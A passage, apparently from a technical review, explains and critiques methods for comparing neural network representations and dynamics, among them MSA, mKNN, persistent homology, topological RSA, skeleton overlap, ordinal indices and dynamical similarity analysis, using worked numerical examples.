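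MSA can also give a sizeable distance between networks whose intrinsic distances are almost the same. For example, replacing x₂ by x₂ + 0.001 sin(500x₂) on the flat sheet moves no point by more than 0.001. The sheet stays flat, so no distance along it changes by more than 0.002. But the spacing between neighbouring points now varies from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original value, and the MSA distance is about 0.27. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino construct finer and steeper ripples for which Procrustes distance approaches 0 while MSA approaches 1. This matters to anyone estimating a network's function from data, because a fitted curve can pass very close to all the right points and still have the wrong slopes.

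Two representations can have identical pullback metrics and still differ, because G describes only the immediate surroundings of each input. The MSA distance between the flat sheet and the cylinder with five turns is exactly zero, yet the cylinder puts five different inputs at almost every one of its points. No later layer could tell those five apart, whereas a later layer reading the flat sheet could do so easily. The Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral without touching itself, avoids this overlap, but a linear decoder still could not read out position along the spiral as it can on a flat sheet. Since each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, extrinsic geometry affects what the network can compute next.

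### Rich and lazy networks

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first tried MSA on networks that learn the same task in different ways. In the "rich" regime, a network changes its hidden layer to pick out features useful for the task. In the "lazy" regime, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point, and the network relies on a suitable readout from it. Researchers can produce either regime by choosing the size of the starting weights.

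A fixed linear map placed points from a plane in a 100-dimensional input space. A network with one hidden layer of 500 units classified each point by which of several equal wedges of a disc it belonged to. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the rich networks and 10 in the lazy ones.

Procrustes similarity between trained rich and lazy networks was nearly perfect, but their MSA similarity was low compared with that between networks of the same regime with different random seeds. The difference came mostly from inputs near the class boundaries, where the rich networks had stretched their representations, pushing other points together around the class centres. The lazy networks kept their irregular initial geometry.

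Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also varied the regime, the number of classes (two or five) and the random seed. MSA similarity fell in even steps as the networks differed in more of these respects, while the other measures varied much less. When they varied the three settings one after another, however, Procrustes, RSA and a nonlinear version of CKA ranked the pairs of networks in exactly the same order as MSA, although their scores stayed within a narrow range near the top of the scale. A researcher with reference scores from other seeds might have drawn much the same conclusions from them, so the comparison is weaker evidence for looking at intrinsic geometry than it first appears.

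The regimes also differ before any training. With small weights, the hidden units respond almost linearly, so a rich network starts with a nearly undistorted copy of the plane. With large weights, most units start close to their maximum or minimum. Part of the MSA distance between the trained networks therefore comes from how the lazy ones were initialized rather than from learning. Comparing each network with its own starting point is more informative here, and it shows that the rich networks moved far while the lazy ones hardly moved.

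### Remembering two angles

The same approach extends to recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose state at each moment depends on the previous state as well as the current input. Pellegrino and Chadwick show that if m coordinates describe the possible input signals, the states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra one.

An RNN was trained to receive two angles in sequence, hold them in memory for a variable delay, and then output them in the same order. At any moment during the delay, the network's possible states formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with one direction around it for each angle. The torus took shape as the angles came in and stayed stable over the delay. During recall, the network compressed it along the direction of the angle it was not currently reporting.

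Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino gave this task to RNNs and to state-space models (SSMs), networks built from blocks with linear internal dynamics (here, two blocks with a nonlinear step between them). They first compared each model with itself at different times. The geometry of the torus stayed similar throughout the delay in the RNN but not in the SSM. The SSM's torus may have changed because linear dynamics cannot hold a ring or torus of stable states, so the model has to keep its memories in rotating activity, which shears the torus.

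To compare the two architectures, they treated time as a third coordinate alongside the angles. G is then a 3-by-3 matrix that also describes how fast the state moves and in what direction relative to the effect of each angle. They compared MSA with RSA and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule to each network's activity over time and compares the rules.

| Measure | What the similarities looked like |
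|---|---|
| RSA | A trained RNN was as similar to an untrained SSM as to a trained one |
| DSA | Untrained RNNs were the models most similar to trained SSMs |
| MSA | Similarity depended on both architecture and training |

The rank correlation between RSA's ordering of the models and DSA's was only 0.4, and MSA's ordering correlated at 0.8 with each. These correlations are based on only four kinds of model (two architectures at two stages of training), so a single swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. It is also hard to say which ordering is right, because the experiment has no independent measure of how alike the computations were. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino favour MSA because its similarities follow the labels they gave the models, but an untrained RNN might well share more of its dynamics with a trained SSM than its label suggests.

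### What MSA needs

Computing J requires a way to differentiate the network's function, which is routine for an artificial network. For a brain, a researcher must first fit a model to the recordings, which usually takes dense sampling, whereas RSA and CKA work with sparse data. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino name this as a limitation, along with the need for a well-characterised input manifold. Stimuli that vary by one or two angles meet that need, but the set of all natural photographs has no known coordinates.

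They got around this by studying small slices of the inputs. For the image classifier ResNet-18, they blended three photographs to make a two-dimensional family of images, and found that the geometry changed progressively from layer to layer. For Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text, they blended the encodings of four prompts. Each blend gives a probability distribution over images, so they replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much that distribution changes when the blend changes slightly. The geometry shifted steadily as they turned up the guidance, a setting that controls how closely the images follow the prompt. They presented this experiment mainly to show that the method runs on large models. In both cases the scores apply only to the chosen slice, and other photographs or prompts could give different scores.

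Strong compression creates another difficulty. In a second task, Pellegrino and Chadwick gave an RNN two noisy signals and a cue telling it which one to judge. As the time to answer approached, the network compressed the direction of the irrelevant signal almost to nothing. Suppose two networks do this, one shrinking the irrelevant direction to a hundredth of its length and the other to a thousandth, and are otherwise identical. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 100, and the spectral ratio distance is 0.9, even though both networks solve the task in the same way, by discarding the irrelevant signal.

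Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that different architectures can produce the same pullback metric, so a perfect match would not show that two networks have the same wiring. They leave open whether networks with different architectures but the same metric perform different kinds of computation.

### Random walks over samples

Diffusion geometry estimates the layout of a manifold from sampled activations, without a Jacobian. The usual construction gives every pair of samples a weight that falls off quickly with the distance between them. Dividing each row of the matrix of weights by its sum gives a Markov matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the probability that a random walker at sample i moves to sample j in one step. If the weights fall off fast enough, the walker can only move between close neighbours, so on a horseshoe-shaped manifold it has to go around the bend to get from one end to the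 other. Raising P to the power t gives the probabilities after t steps, and larger t brings out coarser structure.

Khandait and Gerken (2026) prove in *From Layers to Networks* that one can rewrite CKA, and any other measure that centres its similarity tables and is unaffected by their scale, in terms of Markov matrices. For CKA, one divides the centred table by N times its largest absolute entry, where N is the number of samples, and then adds 1/N to every entry. In the square from the first section, corner A has inner products 2, 0, −2 and 0 with A, B, C and D. The largest absolute entry is 2 and N is 4, so the walker's probabilities from A are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25. In the rectangle they are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.4, since A is now closer to D than to B.

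Comparing these two matrices gives the ordinary CKA of 0.86. The score falls to 0.75 after two steps of the walk and 0.72 after three, because each step gives more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. This happens because taking t steps with this kind of matrix raises the centred similarity table to the power t.

That is quite different from measuring distance along a manifold. No entry of Khandait and Gerken's matrices can exceed 2/N, so with 1,000 samples the walker never has more than a 0.2% chance of moving to any particular sample, however close. It can jump almost anywhere, including across the gap in the horseshoe. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge in an appendix that a single step of their walk is close to uniform, but argue that the theory does not depend on short steps. They take their results on the ReSi benchmark of similarity measures as evidence that the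 approach is still useful.

Khandait and Gerken's more distinctive step is to compare whole networks, whereas most measures compare one layer with one layer and leave the researcher to choose the pair. They multiply the Markov matrices of several layers in each network, a technique known as alternating diffusion, and then apply CKA to the two products. A walker on the combined matrix takes one step in each layer. With two layers, it is likely to get from sample i to sample j only if some third sample is similar to i in one layer and to j in the other.

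Alternating diffusion comes from work on combining several sensors that observe the same event. It recovers what the sensors have in common if the disturbances affecting each sensor are independent of one another given the event. The layers of a network do not satisfy this condition, because each layer computes its activations from the one before. Khandait and Gerken call the assumption an idealisation, and for some tasks they choose widely spaced layers.

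Multiplying the layers together also loses information about what each layer contributes. Suppose one network represents four inputs as the square in its first layer and as the rectangle in its second, while another network has the rectangle first and the square second. The two products are identical, so the distance between the networks is zero, even though one stretches what the other compresses. Long products also cause a numerical problem because they approach a matrix whose entries are all 1/N, whatever the network. Khandait and Gerken therefore combine at most eight layers.

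## Comparing neighbourhoods and topology

It is easier to identify which inputs are neighbours than to measure distances along a manifold. Several measures compare little more than neighbours and discard some or all of the distances.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) compares lists of neighbours. For each input i, a researcher lists the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in one network, Nₖ(i), and does the same in the other network, N′ₖ(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all N inputs:

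mKNN = (1/N) Σ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

The score reaches 1 when all the lists agree. For unrelated networks, the expected score is k/(N−1), or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs. A score that looks low may therefore still be far above chance.

Suppose two networks each represent four inputs, A, B, C and D, with a single unit. The activations are 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the first network and 0, 1, 4 and 16 in the second.

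| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 2 | 3 |
| A–C | 3 | 4 |
| C–D | 4 | 12 |
| B–D | 6 | 15 |
| A–D | 7 | 16 |

The distances come in the same order in both networks, so every input has the same k nearest neighbours for any k, and mKNN is 1. RSA is also 1 with Spearman's correlation and about 0.96 with Pearson's. But the gap between C and D is four times the gap between A and B in the first network and twelve times in the second.

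Stretching can also leave mKNN unchanged in two dimensions. In the square and the rectangle from the first section, A's two nearest neighbours are B and D, however long the rectangle becomes. With k = 2, mKNN stays at 1 as the rectangle lengthens, while linear CKA falls. With k = 1, mKNN has no definite value, because A is equally far from B and D in the square. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) point out this problem with ties and note that mKNN doesn't depend on the order of neighbours within a list.

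### Connected components and loops

Topology is the study of properties that stay the same when a shape is bent or stretched without tearing or gluing, such as how many separate pieces it has and whether it has a hole. Neighbour lists are not topological, because stretching a sheet far enough in one direction changes which points are closest. But a finite set of activations is just a set of separate points, so any topological method first needs a rule for which of them to connect.

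Persistent homology avoids choosing a single cut-off by trying them all.

1. At a threshold of zero, every input is a separate component.
2. As the threshold grows, link any two inputs whose distance does not exceed it, and fill in a triangle once all three of its sides are present.
3. Record the threshold at which each component merges into another, and the thresholds at which each loop appears and at which triangles fill it in.

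In the square, all four sides appear at a threshold of 2, which joins the four components into one and creates a loop. The diagonals fill in the loop at 2.83. In the rectangle, the short sides appear at 2, leaving two components. The long sides join these at 4 and create a loop that lasts until 4.47. Both shapes therefore form one component with one loop, but at different scales.

Features that last over a wide range of thresholds are more likely to belong to the underlying shape than to the accidents of sampling. If images of a turning object cover the full turn, their activations may form a ring, whose loop appears as soon as neighbouring images are linked. With a horseshoe, a loop can only appear once the threshold is wide enough to bridge the gap. (The torus in the previous section has two independent loops.)

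The recorded thresholds do not identify which inputs are joined. Swapping B and C in the square leaves the thresholds unchanged, although A is now next to C instead of B. Barannikov and colleagues developed representation topology divergence, which avoids this problem by using the pairing of inputs between networks. At each threshold, it compares the links in one network with a combined graph that contains every link in either network. An interval opens when the combined graph joins two groups that are still separate in the first network, and closes when they are joined there too. The divergence is the total length of these intervals. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Barannikov and colleagues first divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile, and by default they average the result over ten random subsets of 500 inputs. They combine both directions because exchanging the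 networks can change the result.

For the four inputs on a line, we can divide by the largest distance instead, to keep the arithmetic short. A and B join at 1/7, or 0.14, in the first network and at 1/16, or 0.06, in the second, which gives an interval of 0.08. B and C add another 0.10, for a total of 0.18. In the other direction, the only interval comes from D, which joins the rest at 0.57 in the first network and 0.75 in the second, so the total is also 0.18. The divergence is not zero, even though the same groups join in the same order in both networks, because it depends on the distances at which they join.

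Barannikov and colleagues applied the divergence to two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, during training. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that the activations moved steadily closer to those of the finished network. Many simpler measures also fall as a network approaches its final state. The survey also reports that the divergence between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, which would be useful evidence that the differences matter, but it calls for more experiments on this relationship.

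*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) argues that the size of a divergence is hard to interpret because it has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, so values from different experiments can't be compared. The paper proposes a symmetric version of the divergence and a separate similarity score on a fixed scale.

### Compressing the smallest and largest distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte take a position between full distances and neighbour lists. Their topological RSA replaces each distance d in the dissimilarity matrix with

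- 0, if d is at most a lower bound l
- (d − l)/(u − l), if d lies between l and an upper bound u
- 1, if d is at least u

With l at zero and u at the largest distance, the method is ordinary RSA. When l and u are close together, the matrix becomes almost a yes-or-no table of which inputs are neighbours.

They compress the smallest distances because differences among them may be mostly measurement noise. They also compress the largest because, once a brain can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart does not help. A high-dimensional space also has many directions in which to move away from a point, so the exact layout of distant clusters may vary between individuals without affecting the computation.

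A second version links only pairs closer than u and measures the shortest path along the links, which better approximates distance along a manifold. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 stimuli arranged in a figure of eight that is either flat or bent, and either crosses itself or narrowly misses. Ordinary distances mainly separated the flat shapes from the bent ones, whereas path lengths separated the shapes that cross from those that do not, because a crossing provides a shortcut between many pairs of stimuli. The drawback is that the path between two stimuli depends on which other stimuli the experiment includes.

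Topological RSA was tested on brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The task was to identify which of eight brain regions one person's matrix came from, by finding the region whose average matrix across the other 23 people was closest to it. Settings that preserved most of the geometry and settings close to a yes-or-no table did about equally well (p = 0.43 for the difference). Settings that kept only the distinctions among the closest pairs did worse. The best result came with l at the 40th percentile of distances and u at the 65th, but many other settings were nearly as good.

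Lin and Kriegeskorte ran a similar test on ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier with different random seeds, this time identifying layers. The two kinds of setting again performed alike at low noise. When they added more noise to the distances, the geometric settings did better, which counts against the idea that compressing distances is a good way to remove noise. They conclude that topological descriptions should not generally replace geometric ones. Their results show that one can discard much of the variation in distance and still tell regions and layers apart. However, they ranked the distances before compressing them, so the order of the intermediate distances still contributed to the match. The two sets of points on a line would be identical under this method.

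### H0 skeleton overlap

Persistent homology also provides a way to discard the distances completely. The part of it that deals with connected components is called H0. Each time two components merge, one particular link joins them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares these links.

The links that cause mergers form a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the pairs from the closest to the furthest and keeping a link only if it connects two groups that are still separate. That is exactly when a component disappears in persistent homology. A tree on N inputs always has N − 1 links, so if T and T′ are the trees of the two networks,

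H0 skeleton overlap = |T ∩ T′| / (N − 1)

On the line, the algorithm keeps A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those two are already connected, and keeps C–D. Both networks have the same tree, so the overlap is 1.

You and colleagues also define a distance-aware version, in which a shared link counts in full only if its length agrees. They divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile and give a shared link with normalised lengths d and d′ the weight

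w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

Each weight is the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one, raised to the power 1/τ. The tolerance τ controls how strict the comparison is. The score is the sum of the weights divided by N − 1. They weight the shared neighbours in mKNN in the same way.

For the points on a line, again dividing by the largest distance, the results are:

| Link | First network | Second network | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
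|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| B–C | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.015 |
| C–D | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.066 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The same two networks have an overlap of 1, 0.62 or 0.03, depending on how closely the lengths have to agree. The strict score also depends on the normalisation. If we divide by the distance between A and B instead, that link matches perfectly and the score at τ = 0.1 rises from 0.03 to 0.34. You and colleagues found that their overall results held with other percentiles, but the choice clearly matters in a small sample. At their strictest tolerance, 0.0001, two lengths that differ by one part in 10,000 have a weight of only 0.37. We should therefore expect almost any two separately trained networks to score near zero at that setting.

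### Is the skeleton global?

You and colleagues present skeleton overlap as the global counterpart of mKNN. Their formal argument starts from two clusters of points on a line, one at 0, 1, …, k and the other at 3k + 2, 3k + 3, …, 4k + 2. Each cluster has k + 1 points and is k units long, and the gap between them is 2k + 2. The k nearest neighbours of any point are therefore the other points in its own cluster, so the nearest-neighbour graph has two unconnected parts. A spanning tree has to connect all the points. However the points are divided into two groups, the tree includes the shortest link between the groups (the "cut property"). Here, that is the link from k to 3k + 2, which does not appear in any point's list of k nearest neighbours.

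The proof is correct, but it concerns connectedness, whereas skeleton overlap is an average over links. With k = 10, the example has 22 points and 21 links, only one of which crosses the gap between the clusters. Reversing the order of the second cluster changes which of its inputs is closest to the first, but skeleton overlap falls only to 20/21, or 0.95. Randomly shuffling the inputs within the first cluster, without moving either cluster, lowers the overlap to about 0.57 on average. So in You and colleagues' example, skeleton overlap is much more sensitive to local disorder than to a change in how the clusters connect. mKNN with k = 10 stays at 1 after either change.

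The cut property also implies that more than half the links in any such tree join an input to its nearest neighbour. If one group consists of a single input and the other of all the rest, the shortest link between them joins that input to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore contains every input's link to its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can serve at most two inputs, so at least N/2 of the tree's N − 1 links are nearest-neighbour links. For the 1,024 inputs that You and colleagues use, that is at least 512 of 1,023. On the line with A, B, C and D, all three links are of this kind.

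You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the skeleton does not capture the full global geometry. They use "global" to mean that the links together connect all the inputs, and that whether a link belongs to the tree depends on what shorter links have already connected. These properties distinguish the skeleton from a list of neighbours, but they seem too weak to support reading a high overlap as agreement about large-scale layout. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the scores from mKNN and skeleton overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if both mostly measured local agreement.

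A rearrangement that Soares and colleagues use against mKNN is a harder test. In the first network, three tight clusters of 11 inputs each are centred at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 10), so the third is close to the first. In the second network, the third cluster moves to (20, 10), close to the second. Nothing changes within the clusters, so mKNN with k = 10 is still 1. The tree loses only the link between the first and third clusters, so skeleton overlap is 31/32, or 0.97.

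### Comparing the order of distances

Soares and colleagues propose two measures that respond more strongly to such changes without using the sizes of distances. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets of inputs i, j and k for which both networks agree on whether i is closer to j or to k. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) uses four different inputs and compares the distance between i and j with the distance between k and l. In the three-cluster example, the result of this comparison changes for every triplet with one input from each cluster, so TSI is at most 0.76.

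A TSI of 0.8 means the networks agree on 80% of the comparisons. If ties are rare, independent representations have an expected score of 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs or units. Random sampling makes the indices practical for large datasets. About 18,400 triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

TSI is closely related to mKNN. If there are no ties, TSI is 1 exactly when mKNN is 1 for every k from 1 to N − 2, because an input's nearest neighbour, its nearest two, its nearest three and so on together determine the order of all its neighbours. Below 1, the two measures can differ widely. With 1,000 inputs, each input is the anchor in 498,501 comparisons, and only 45 of these are between two of its ten nearest neighbours, so scrambling the order of those ten would hardly affect TSI. A high TSI is therefore mainly evidence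 about the broad layout, and mKNN with a small k is more informative about immediate neighbours.

QSI can detect some changes that TSI misses. Soares and colleagues consider four inputs at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and then move the last one to D + 1. Each input's neighbours stay in the same order, so TSI is 1, but QSI falls to 1/3 because the move creates two exact ties between distances. QSI would stay at 1 if the last input moved to D + 1.1 instead, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how far the input has moved.

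The two indices also lead back to RSA. Kendall's correlation compares two lists by counting the pairs of entries that come in the same order in both. Soares and colleagues prove that applying it to all the pairwise distances, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, gives

4/(N + 1) × TSI + (N − 3)/(N + 1) × QSI

with an adjustment for ties. For large N almost all of the weight is on QSI. Ordinal similarity is thus a form of RSA with a rank correlation, and a perfect score is second-order isomorphism only in a weak sense.

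Soares and colleagues also tested the measures' response to outliers by displacing 2% of the inputs in one copy of a representation. TSI stayed at about 0.94 or above, while CKA and mKNN fell almost to zero. This contrast overstates the advantage of comparing orderings, because TSI and mKNN also measured closeness differently. Soares and colleagues attribute mKNN's fall to its use of dot products, which can make a single input with very large activations a neighbour of many ordinary inputs. TSI used Euclidean distance, which places an extreme outlier far from every other input.

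The order of distances constrains the geometry more tightly when there are more inputs. On the line with A, B, C and D, both indices are 1 despite the uneven stretching. If we add inputs at 2 and 5.5 in the first network, and the second network stretches each segment of the line evenly, the new inputs are at 2.5 and 11.5 in the second. In the first network, A is 2 away from the first new input, and D is 1.5 away from the second. In the second network those distances are 2.5 and 4.5, so their order is reversed and QSI is no longer 1. Soares and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleindessner and von Luxburg that, under suitable conditions, the order of distances determines the whole arrangement, apart from its position, orientation and scale, as the number of inputs goes to infinity. Perfect agreement in order over thousands of varied inputs would therefore be strong evidence of a shared geometry,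 although it is weak evidence over four.

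## Comparing dynamics with dynamical similarity analysis

Comparisons of neighbours and distances treat a network's states as a set of points and leave out which state follows which. In a recurrent network, that order can be the heart of the computation, because each state comes from the one before by a rule f:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), input)

Once training is over, the rule f stays the same from step to step, and it determines what the network remembers, forgets or repeats.

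Two single-unit networks can both follow the rule x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + b(t), where b(t) is the input, but have different values of a. Suppose both start at zero and receive an input of 1 for three steps, then nothing. If a = 1, the state rises to 1, 2 and 3 and stays at 3, so the network has counted its inputs. If a = 0.5, the state rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, then halves at every step until almost no trace of the inputs remains.

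### Attractors

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards, and a stable fixed point is the simplest kind. A network with several stable fixed points can store one of several options, such as which button someone last pressed. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points and can store a quantity, like the count above. If the line closes into a loop, it becomes a ring attractor, which can store an angle. Neuroscientists use ring attractors to model how the brain keeps track of the direction the head is facing. In a limit cycle, the network keeps going round the same loop of states.

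Networks can use different attractors to solve the same problem. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2025), 90 recurrent networks learned to report whether the sum of three input numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, was divisible by three. Some used a limit cycle, in which each number shifted the network forwards or backwards along the loop by a fixed amount. In another network, the final states formed six clusters arranged in a hexagon, each at a fixed point, and the inputs moved the network around the hexagon from one cluster to the next. Another network moved along a row of attractors.

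*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training method that penalises networks whose activity linearly predicts that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved classic neuroscience-style tasks without relying on fixed-point attractors.

### Topological conjugacy

Two networks can also follow the same rule while their states look quite different. Mathematicians make this idea precise with topological conjugacy. Two systems with rules f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible relabelling h of states, with a continuous inverse, such that

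h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In words, taking a step in the first system and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then taking a step in the second.

Suppose f halves a number and g divides it by eight. Starting from 2, repeatedly applying f gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Cubing these numbers gives 8, 1, 0.125 and about 0.016, which is the sequence g produces starting from 8. Cubing is continuous and invertible, so the two systems are conjugate, even though it greatly changes the relative distances between states. A system that doubles its state at every step is not conjugate to either of them, because its states move away from zero instead of towards it.

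Conjugacy preserves the features that distinguish one kind of attractor from another. If x is a fixed point of f, then g(h(x)) = h(f(x)) = h(x), so h(x) is a fixed point of g. A system with two stable fixed points therefore cannot be conjugate to a system with one. A ring attractor cannot correspond to a line segment, because no continuous, invertible map takes a ring to a line segment.

Nobody knows h in advance, so a direct test would have to search an infinite-dimensional space of possible relabellings (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026, *Beyond DSA*).

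### The Koopman operator

One way round this is to study measurements of the states rather than the states themselves. A measurement u assigns a number to every state, such as the activation of one unit or the square of that activation. The Koopman operator K turns each measurement into the one that gives its value a step later:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x))

K is linear even when f is not, because the value of u + v one step later is the value of u one step later plus that of v.

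Here is a small nonlinear system in which this helps:

- x₁ becomes 0.5x₁
- x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + x₁²

The squared term makes the rule nonlinear. But x₁² becomes 0.25x₁² at the next step, so if we add it to the list of measurements, the next values of x₁, x₂ and x₁² are each a weighted sum of the three current values. For example, if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the list (2, 1, 4) becomes (1, 4.8, 1). A 3-by-3 matrix now describes the nonlinear system exactly. Most systems need an infinite list of measurements for an exact description, so researchers use a finite list and accept some error.

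Koopman operators are useful for comparing networks because conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues. Suppose a measurement v of the second system is multiplied by λ at every step, so that v(g(y)) = λv(y). Then v(h(x)) is a measurement of the first system that is also multiplied by λ at every step, because v(h(f(x))) = v(g(h(x))) = λv(h(x)). In the halving example, x has the eigenvalue 1/2 and x³ has 1/8, while in the other system y has 1/8 and the cube root of y has 1/2. A researcher will see that the eigenvalues match only if the measurements include the cube and the cube root.

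### How DSA works

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, turned these ideas into dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It has four steps.

1. **Delay embedding.** Put each state side by side with the p states before it, to make one long vector: x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − pτ), where τ is the interval between measurements. These past values serve as the list of measurements.
2. **Reduction.** Stack the long vectors from all trials and times into one table, compute its singular value decomposition, and keep the r strongest directions. Then whiten the coordinates in these directions, as some shape metrics do.
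3. **Linear fit.** Find the r-by-r matrix A that best predicts the coordinates at the next step from the current ones. This matrix approximates the Koopman operator.
4. **Alignment.** Do the same for the other network, and compute

d(Ax, Ay) = min ‖Ax − C Ay C⁻¹‖

over all rotations and reflections C.

Past values can make up for what we did not record. Suppose a network goes round the square from the first section in the order A, B, C, D, and we record only its first unit. The activations are −1, 1, 1, −1, repeating. The current value does not determine the next one, since a 1 may be followed by 1 or −1, but the previous value does, because x(t + 1) = −x(t − 1). A theorem by Floris Takens gives conditions under which enough delayed values reconstruct the whole system from partial recordings like this one.

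C appears twice in the last step because A maps states to states. If z = Cx, then the next value of z is CAx, which equals CAC⁻¹z, so rotating the states changes the matrix from A to CAC⁻¹. Procrustes distance needs only one C because it aligns points rather than rules. The Procrustes problem has an exact solution, but finding the best C here generally does not, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which levelled off after about 200 iterations. They also use an angular version of the distance, which runs from 0 to π.

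A distance of zero means the two fitted matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they have the same eigenvalues. To test only for conjugacy, C could be any invertible matrix, but the result would no longer be a proper distance. Godara and colleagues argue that a good match between the matrices need not come from a relabelling of states.

### Squares, rectangles and the order of states

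If the reduction step keeps every direction in which the activations vary, no invertible linear map of the activations changes the DSA distance. For example, suppose one network visits the corners of the square in the order A, B, C, D, and another visits the corners of the rectangle in the same order. In the first network, a quarter turn takes each state to the next. In the second, the first unit's next value is minus twice the second unit's current value, and the second unit's next value is half the first unit's current value. After whitening, this rule is also a quarter turn, so the DSA distance between the two networks is zero.

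Suppose a third network has the same four states as the square but visits them in the order A, C, B, D. If we pair the networks corner by corner, RSA gives a perfect score, as it did in the first section, even though the rule has changed. The first unit still goes through −1, 1, 1, −1, but the second now changes sign at every step. With one delay, a linear rule can describe this exactly. It makes a quarter turn in two directions and multiplies by −1 in a third. The original square has no third direction, so we can add a row and column of zeros to its matrix to make the sizes match. The DSA distance is then 1.

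RSA's result depends on how we pair the states. If we pair the two networks by time step instead of by corner, the correlation falls from 1 to −0.5. DSA needs no pairing. Ostrow and colleagues pool all the trials before fitting each matrix, so the networks can have different numbers of trials, time steps and units, as long as both matrices have the same rank r. This helps considerably when comparing an artificial network with an animal, since nobody can line up their trials moment by moment.

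The recordings still have to come from networks that receive similar inputs. The fitted rule has no separate term for inputs, so regular patterns in the input can end up in A. If one network receives frequent pulses and another receives hardly any, DSA may measure a difference between their tasks rather than their internal rules.

### Same dynamics, different shape

In their 2023 paper, Ostrow and colleagues first tested DSA on networks with similar dynamics but different geometry. They trained 240 recurrent networks of 50 units each on the three-bit flip-flop task, in which a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must keep outputting the last pulse on each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had earlier found that networks store the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube.

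The networks differed in architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed, but all were tested on the same 64 input sequences. Ostrow and colleagues reduced each network's activity to its ten main directions of variation, then applied DSA with 75 delays and a rank of 100. Under Procrustes distance, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and a linear classifier could identify both with high accuracy. Under DSA, almost all the distances were close to zero and the classifier did little better than chance.

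Distances near zero are the right result if the earlier work was correct, but a measure that missed most differences would produce them too. The task also makes small distances easy to get, because a successful network has to keep its outputs steady between pulses. If it does this with fixed points, the rule fitted to it will mostly leave the state where it is.

Ostrow and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a ring attractor. They simulated a bump of activity moving steadily round a ring of 100 to 250 neurons, then passed every recorded activation s through the function 1/(1 + exp(−βs)). This function always increases with s, so it relabels the states invertibly. Because they applied it after the simulation, we know that the underlying dynamics were identical without relying on earlier analysis. Raising β from 0.1 to 4 narrowed the bump and bent the ring out of its plane. Procrustes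 distance from the original ring grew, while the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on its scale from 0 to π.

Ostrow and colleagues also tested whether DSA responds when the topology does change. They cut the ring into a curved line by removing neurons at one end, then made the line progressively less curved. All the lines were close to one another under DSA, but the distance jumped almost to π/2 once about 90% of the connections that close the ring were in place. They had expected the jump to come slightly before the ring was complete, since noise can carry the activity across a small gap.

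In a separate check, they compared two networks of different architectures that had learned to produce sine waves. The networks scored as highly similar only with the full method. The similarity disappeared when they removed the delays, or when they kept the delays but replaced the linear fit with Procrustes distance on the delayed activations.

### Same average, different dynamics

In the reverse case, networks have different dynamics but the same shape. Ostrow and colleagues used three models, from Galgali and colleagues, of how a brain might decide between two options from noisy evidence. The first has two stable fixed points, so it settles on one choice or the other. The second has a line attractor and adds up the evidence without losing any. The third has a single stable fixed point, so the effect of earlier evidence gradually fades. Galgali and colleagues had adjusted the inputs to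 the second and third models until their average trajectories matched those of the first.

Inputs can hide the rule a network follows. The counting network (a = 1) follows the path 0, 1, 2, 3 if its input is 1 at each step. The leaky network (a = 0.5) follows the same path if its inputs are 1, 1.5 and 2, which make up for what it loses.

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each of the three types, with 200 noisy trials per network. A linear classifier using DSA distances identified the network type almost perfectly, while Procrustes distance could not separate the types.

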